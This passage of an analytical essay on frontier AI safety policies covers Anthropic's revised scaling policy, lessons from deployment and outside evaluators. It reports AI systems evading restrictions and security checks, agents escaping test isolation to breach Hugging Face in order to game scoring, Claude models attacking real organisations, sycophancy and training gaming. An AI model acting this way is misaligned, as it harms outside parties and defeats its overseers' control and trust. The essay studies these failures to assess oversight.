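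Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now lists the few things it will do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It recommends the more demanding measures to the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Two new documents partly make up for the change. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they prove more effective and cost about the same. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

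Kaplan explained the decision to TIME much as he might have in 2022. He said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The press took the decision as a retreat. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* called it possibly the start of a "scary slippery slope". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had said from the beginning it would need to revise the policy quickly.

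### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the RSP would reduce risk and judged how each had turned out.

| What Anthropic hoped for | What it says happened |
|---|---|
| Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model | This worked, and led to better filters against chemical and biological misuse |
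| Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become standards or laws (the "race to the top") | This largely worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and California, New York and the EU began to require such frameworks |
| Reaching a capability threshold would persuade others that the risk was real | This mostly failed, because nobody could say for certain when a model had passed a threshold |
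| Governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company | Government action has been slow, and US policy has moved toward competitiveness and growth |

Anthropic is assessing itself here, though more critically than it had to. Mostly safeguards and paperwork worked, and a company can provide those while it continues to sell its models. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. The hopes that failed were those that might have led to a general slowdown. This is the pattern one would expect if competition rewards safeguards but not restraint.

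In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. The filters required work from many busy teams, and a public goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate. He is less sure that the effort was worth it, or that Anthropic was right to prioritize protecting model weights over dull but broader security work. He also observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. They now require published safety policies, but nothing close to a pause.

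The failure of the thresholds is a serious problem for the plan to sound an alarm. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial in a real laboratory, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. A company in that position has enough evidence to worry its own staff but too little to convince a government, and Amodei described himself as being in that position in 2024.

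### Whether the change refutes the theory

Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the main goals of such policies, an idea he helped develop in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He also says Anthropic always reserved the right to drop commitments that its competitors did not share, although Williams and Freund's history shows that the first version of the policy gave it much less room to do so than the second. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In 2024 Perrigo described the policy as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the safeguards were ready, and presented it as central to the race to the top.

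On the narrower reading, version 3.0 applies the lesson of 2022: a company that holds back alone loses to its competitors, so it should not promise to do so and should instead work on safeguards that others might copy. Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, but he now expects a few companies with committed employees to do good work and the rest to match whatever parts of it the public can see. This is more realistic, though it gives rivals little reason to match the parts the public can't see.

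The ambitious version of the theory has been less successful. Amodei had wanted to change the industry so that responsible companies no longer lost out. By February 2026 Anthropic was worth about $380 billion and other developers had adopted policies like its own, but it still believed it would lose out if it stopped alone. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had told Perrigo in 2024 that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

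Karnofsky also doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the present industry. In that game both players prefer mutual care to mutual rushing, so both would accept an enforceable agreement. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. Such a company may prefer a race it could win to an orderly industry in which it stays third. If mutual care is worth only 1 to it instead of 3, it will refuse any agreement, and it will match a rival's care only if the reward for care exceeds 3.

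Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic faces a collective action problem, its own reasoning implies that it should push harder for binding regulation than it has. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". They first reacted negatively to the change but came to think that an honest policy is better than a pledge the company would not have kept.

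By their description, the new policy also has a drawback. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Two companies following the old rule will both stay careful, because neither sees the other rush. If both follow the new rule, each may wait for the other to move first. When the reward for care is between 1 and 2, it is stable for both companies to be careful or for both to rush, and which one happens depends on the opening move.

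The old exception also undercuts Kaplan's explanation. The second version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were moving ahead without equivalent ones, so the company did not need to abolish the pledge to keep up. Karnofsky's reasons explain the decision better. He says that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, which created enormous pressure to find that it was not. He felt that pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also doubts that invoking the exception would have alarmed anyone, and expects that other developers would have learned from it that they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient.

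## What release and limited use have revealed

Iterative deployment assumes that developers learn things from use that they cannot learn from testing. This is its easiest premise to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of problems with their models. These accounts usually show whether a problem was discovered during training or testing, in limited use, after public release, or only after it had harmed somebody outside the company.

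### What GPT-3's customers did

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020, it prepared for propaganda and malware, but then found racist roleplay and advertisements for dubious medicines. It had not foreseen some of the misuse, and it had underestimated how common other kinds would be. Use has the clearest advantage over testing in showing how common a misuse is. A company can guess before release that people will ask a language model for racist stories, but it can't find out how many will until it has customers.

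OpenAI was slow to act on some of this misuse because it had no clear policy on it. It also found that academic tests of language models were a poor guide to the problems it saw. Some relied on multiple-choice questions, for instance, and others used prompts written in a different style from real customers' prompts. As the doctrine predicts, use of the models led to better testing. OpenAI developed new tests and filters in response to what it found, and used them to clean the training data for later models.

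The case would be stronger with more numbers. OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of actors, but it did not say how many customers it had or how many cases there were of each kind of misuse, and it could not know how many actors it had missed. A careful propagandist is harder to spot than a spammer who generates the same advertisement thousands of times, so propaganda may have been more common than it appeared. Most of these lessons also came from limited access rather than public release.

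### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The best-documented problem to emerge after a public release is the sycophancy caused by an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

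The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can reward flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also made several other changes that each looked beneficial alone, but it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

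OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly measured whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

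OpenAI then chose to release the update despite the testers' misgivings, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the flawed model for about three days before the first fix, and about five days before the old version was fully restored.

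OpenAI said in its first post about the episode (copied on the Longterm Wiki) that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At most that many people used the flawed update, since many weekly users would not have used ChatGPT on those days. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of harm. If, for example, the update had led one user in 100,000 to make a seriously bad decision, that would be up to 5,000 people.

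The episode supports iterative deployment in one respect, because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and so could watch what happened and withdraw the update within days. But real users had already tried the model in the A/B test, which missed the flaw. The test was probably large enough, since even a thousandth of ChatGPT's users would be 500,000 people a week. It missed the flaw because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattering answers. A full release judged by the same ratings might well have looked like a success. OpenAI spent the weekend studying early usage, user feedback and internal signals, but has not explained which of these exposed the flaw.

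OpenAI also realised how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A month-long trial with a few thousand testers would not have revealed this change in habits, which took a year and involved much of the public. But OpenAI could have learned of it by studying how people used the existing version, without releasing a new one.

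One of the main lessons OpenAI took from this release was to be more willing to withhold the next one. Most of the remedies it announced apply before release. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

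Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying until it got past. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on the website GitHub. The model got around its restrictions and posted them there. In another case, it looked for solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

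OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. It also built a monitor that checks the whole course of a task and can pause it, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something the user would never have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor, though this included an attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

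This is a good argument for trying out a model on a small scale, but a weaker one for releasing models to the public, because nobody outside the company was using this one. OpenAI also says that the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, and the second example seems to have been one too. Both are as much examples of testing as of use, though the testing was longer and more realistic than what OpenAI had done before.

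OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. The method was a harmless technique for training small language models, but OpenAI could not take it back, just as it could not have taken back GPT-2's weights after releasing them.

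### Hugging Face

OpenAI published its post about the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The same day, it worked out that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. It announced the break-in the next day.

The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them, and had tried to isolate the models from the internet. It ran many copies as separate agents, each working on its own task, but they found ways to reach the internet and to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorised message board by 13 July, and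 that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the public models on the company's site. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

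Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from that group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them so they could fool the scoring, not to steal the answers. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their results.

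Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI received its own alert about suspicious activity on 19 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity took down one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face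 breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

Neither releasing the models nor withholding them would have prevented the attack. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so in effect OpenAI was already withholding it. Releasing it would probably not have exposed the problem either, because the public would have used a version with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI later found that these could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, so the public might never have seen the behaviour.

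The incident also casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim about the long-running model. By 20 July OpenAI had been running the safeguards it developed for that model for several weeks, so it had probably learned most of the lesson before the attack. But OpenAI (2026) says that it deliberately left those safeguards off during the ExploitGym tests. It makes sense to turn off a filter that makes a model refuse, because the filter would hide what the model can do, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches the model and alerts staff. OpenAI now requires such monitoring on tests of this kind, and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack closely.

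One detail of the incident favours wider access. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it used GLM, a Chinese model with public weights. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. If OpenAI had done this before the attack, Hugging Face might not have needed a public model, so the case supports giving access to defenders more clearly than giving it to everyone.

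### Anthropic's tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A company called Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

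In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company database of several hundred rows and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

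The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. While gathering records for METR to review, the company then found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

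Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the mistake lay more in how people had set up the tests than in the models' behaviour. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment. It now thinks that the models were biased toward reading the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they behaved recklessly. Its earlier system cards had described only milder forms of both problems. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

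Anthropic wrote that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Once it knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. This fits OpenAI's view that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. But Anthropic also thinks the behaviour is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, releasing these models would have been a slow way to discover it.

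Companies do catch some problems before anybody uses a model. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. For example, the model kept adding disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks, and resumed from an earlier version, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to the same post, this did not help with the later incidents because Anthropic had improved its monitoring of training and of its staff's use of AI but had paid less attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

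### Where the problems came to light

| Case | How the problem came to light | Known consequences | Earlier signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 misuse, 2020–22 | Limited access, mostly | Medical spam, racist roleplay and other misuse by hundreds of actors | OpenAI foresaw some of it but thought it would be rarer |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Public release | Up to 500 million people exposed over about five days | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
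| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Training | Three days of training lost | An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also gamed its training |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Limited internal use and testing | Results posted publicly against instructions | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Outside harm, which the victim detected | 41 servers breached, four private repositories copied | Staff saw signs in late May and on 27 June |
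| Anthropic's four incidents, January to July 2026 | A review of old records, after outside harm | Several organisations breached, malicious software run on 15 systems | Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same behaviour |

Public release exposed the problem in only one of these six cases, and some testers in that case had already sensed that something was wrong. In two others, real use on a smaller scale revealed more than the existing tests did. In the sycophancy and Hugging Face cases, the company carried on despite a direct warning. More users would have given OpenAI more warnings but would not have made it more likely to act on them.

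These six cases are not a representative sample, and the companies chose what to publish about them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies have little reason to write about a flaw they found and fixed in an ordinary test, but they can hardly avoid explaining one that millions of people have seen. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often release reveals a problem, but they also leave out any misuse that nobody has noticed.

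Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of the agents' work. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, in some drafting decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have access closer to what American transport accident investigators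 get. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

None of these cases has a comparison group, but OpenAI could create one fairly easily, because it already tries updates on a small share of users. It could keep some updates at 1% of users for a month, record every problem found in that time, and then count how many more appeared only after full release. In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's users was about five million people a week. If most problems appeared during the limited release, OpenAI could learn nearly as much from a longer period of limited access as from public release, while exposing far fewer people to harm. The experiment would not settle this for problems that depend on slow changes in how people use a product, like the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice.

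## Whether other companies followed Anthropic's example

If the race to the top works, other developers should adopt safety practices after Anthropic does, and do so sooner or more thoroughly than they would have otherwise. Published documents can show whether they adopted the practices after Anthropic did. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's example made them act sooner or more thoroughly, because governments, regulators and accidents were also pushing them to adopt such practices.

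### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its RSP, the first frontier safety policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins on 17 May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more have since made the same promise.

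METR compared three policies in August 2024. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted 12, and the December update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still lists 12. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Six of these, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

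If Anthropic's market success were the main reason companies copied it, the number doing so should have kept rising in 2025, when Anthropic was growing fast. The promise companies made to governments in Seoul better explains the jump that followed. But they promised a kind of document that METR had already proposed and Anthropic had been the first to try.

METR also counted how many of the 12 policies contain each of nine elements:

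| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a dangerous model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
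| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Conditions for stopping are less common than the safeguards and paperwork in the first four rows, and some are weak. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR puts NVIDIA in the same group for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It counts xAI as having conditions for halting deployment because xAI sets limits on test scores, including a requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. METR also counted Anthropic among the eight because of a pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later.

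The companies developed different lists of dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it did not meet the criteria for severe harm, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered harmful manipulation.

### What companies did with their policies

A company gives up little by adopting a policy until a test produces an unwelcome result. Google got such a result with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reached none of the company's critical levels, but it set off an early alert for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and bringing in safeguards sooner, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

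Several companies also strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says they did so after tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. Anthropic had reasoned this way when it switched on its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has followed the same rule, treating models as past a threshold when it could not show that they were below it. This shared practice is substantial because it leads companies to add protections when they are unsure how dangerous a model is.

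OpenAI did less well at having updated rules ready before they were needed, which is the purpose of writing rules in advance. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, the highest danger level. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework when it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update in time, and it did pause work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules.

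*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score companies on public evidence that they had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The promises were often vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so a low score could mean that a company did little or that it published little. The first of these promises were made before the RSP, so some of the shared practice the study found may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's policy.

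The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. A panel of academics and governance experts grades companies on public documents and their answers to a survey. Only five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition returned the survey, according to Fortune (2025). Every company in that edition got a D or an F for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI much smarter than people. The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), graded nine companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

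Anthropic led partly because of its transparency and its established safety framework, so companies score well on the index for the kind of documentation that Anthropic pioneered. The index is a poor guide to how safely a company's models behave. For example, the panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests.

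The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Clauses about careless rivals

Part of the retreat is visible in rules for what a company may do when a competitor is less careful. Anthropic introduced one in the second version of its RSP, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024. OpenAI added one six months later, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line at the time. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but if Anthropic's example helped to spread these policies, it may also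 have helped to spread the exceptions.

OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The case for such a clause is that a company adds little danger by offering what an attacker can already get elsewhere. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker gets dangerous help from the rival's model, and *s* the chance of getting it from the company's own. If the attacker tries both and the two chances are independent, then

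risk added by the company = *s* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *s* is 10%. With no rival model available, the company adds 10 percentage points of risk. If a careless release puts *r* at 80%, the company adds only 2 points. It could then relax its safeguards until *s* reached 50% and still add no more than 10 points.

OpenAI's conditions, read strictly, would forbid that, because the total risk would rise from 82% to 90%. They allow safeguards to be relaxed much only when *r* is close to 100%, for example after someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model with no working safeguards. In that case the clause is fairly reasonable, since nobody can recall the weights. It is riskier when the rival runs its model on its own servers and can still fix it. If the rival fixed it and *r* fell to zero, the company's relaxed safeguards would leave a 50% risk instead of 10%. OpenAI's clause does not explicitly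 require OpenAI to tighten them again.

In a less conspicuous part of the same document, OpenAI also lists the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor its safety advisory group considers when deciding whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are good enough. That passage does not require a public announcement.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the company's reasons for accepting a risk. If similar models have few safeguards, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework does not promise that the company will stay ahead of careless developers. It also says that some of its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. That is true of some dangers, but it gives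 every company a reason to wait for the others.

The same version that includes a reason to relax safeguards also strengthens them elsewhere. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind now begins to manage some risks at a lower level of capability, and it raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminals.

Developers with capable models and no policy of their own are the most likely to trigger these clauses, and Anthropic's example seems to have influenced them least. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, never signed the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu signed them but had not published a policy by December 2025.

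### The pledge to host outside evaluators

Anthropic got its quickest response in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and NVIDIA, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The document is voluntary, and the public cannot enforce it.

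OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

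The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

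Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met its pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House document and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He also described Apollo's publishing rights, which are decent but limited. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

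Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. On present evidence, Anthropic promised better access than OpenAI did but chose a less independent evaluator.

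OpenAI had started hosting outside evaluators before either pledge. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and could remove sensitive information from their public summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it removed. Apollo's terms are better on disclosing removals. So Anthropic's pledge can't have given OpenAI the idea, but it may have helped to improve the terms.

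Relations between evaluators and OpenAI's staff have become tense. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

### Practices that became law

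Laws have made some of this compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework is breaking the law. Developers still choose the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but they must describe them in the framework, along with how they respond and how they use third parties to check.

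The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, goes further in its wording. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to a duty to pause, although each company initially judges what is acceptable.

These laws support Anthropic's theory better than the voluntary policies do. As Karnofsky expected, legislators required roughly what the leading companies were already doing, and the requirement also covers competitors that did not want to follow them. Laws have also influenced what companies do. California's law requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. That law was in place before Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports,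 which cover similar topics.

OpenAI keeps its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its voluntary one, which it says it will use where its practices go beyond the law. This may be simply for administrative convenience, or it may be a precaution, because under a law that makes a company follow its own framework, every ambitious promise in that framework becomes a legal liability. But the law has probably widened OpenAI's written coverage in at least one area. The new document includes harmful manipulation among its four kinds of risk, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the old one.

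### How much Anthropic's example explains

Even where companies adopted such policies, it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves. OpenAI says its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies "first introduced by METR", and does not mention Anthropic there. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's policy in a footnote, alongside work by METR, OpenAI and the British government.

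Practices could also spread through people who work with several organisations, as Karnofsky did with METR and Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If all four companies adopted a practice from METR, it would look much as if the other three had copied it from Anthropic.

Other companies sometimes act before Anthropic does. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share models for review up to 30 days before release, an arrangement that could later become mandatory (Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*).

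Two other cases are closer to direct exchange or imitation. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved worryingly, especially when asked to help with misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares this to the written constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. OpenAI admitted that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

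| Practice | Other likely causes | What Anthropic needed to set the example |
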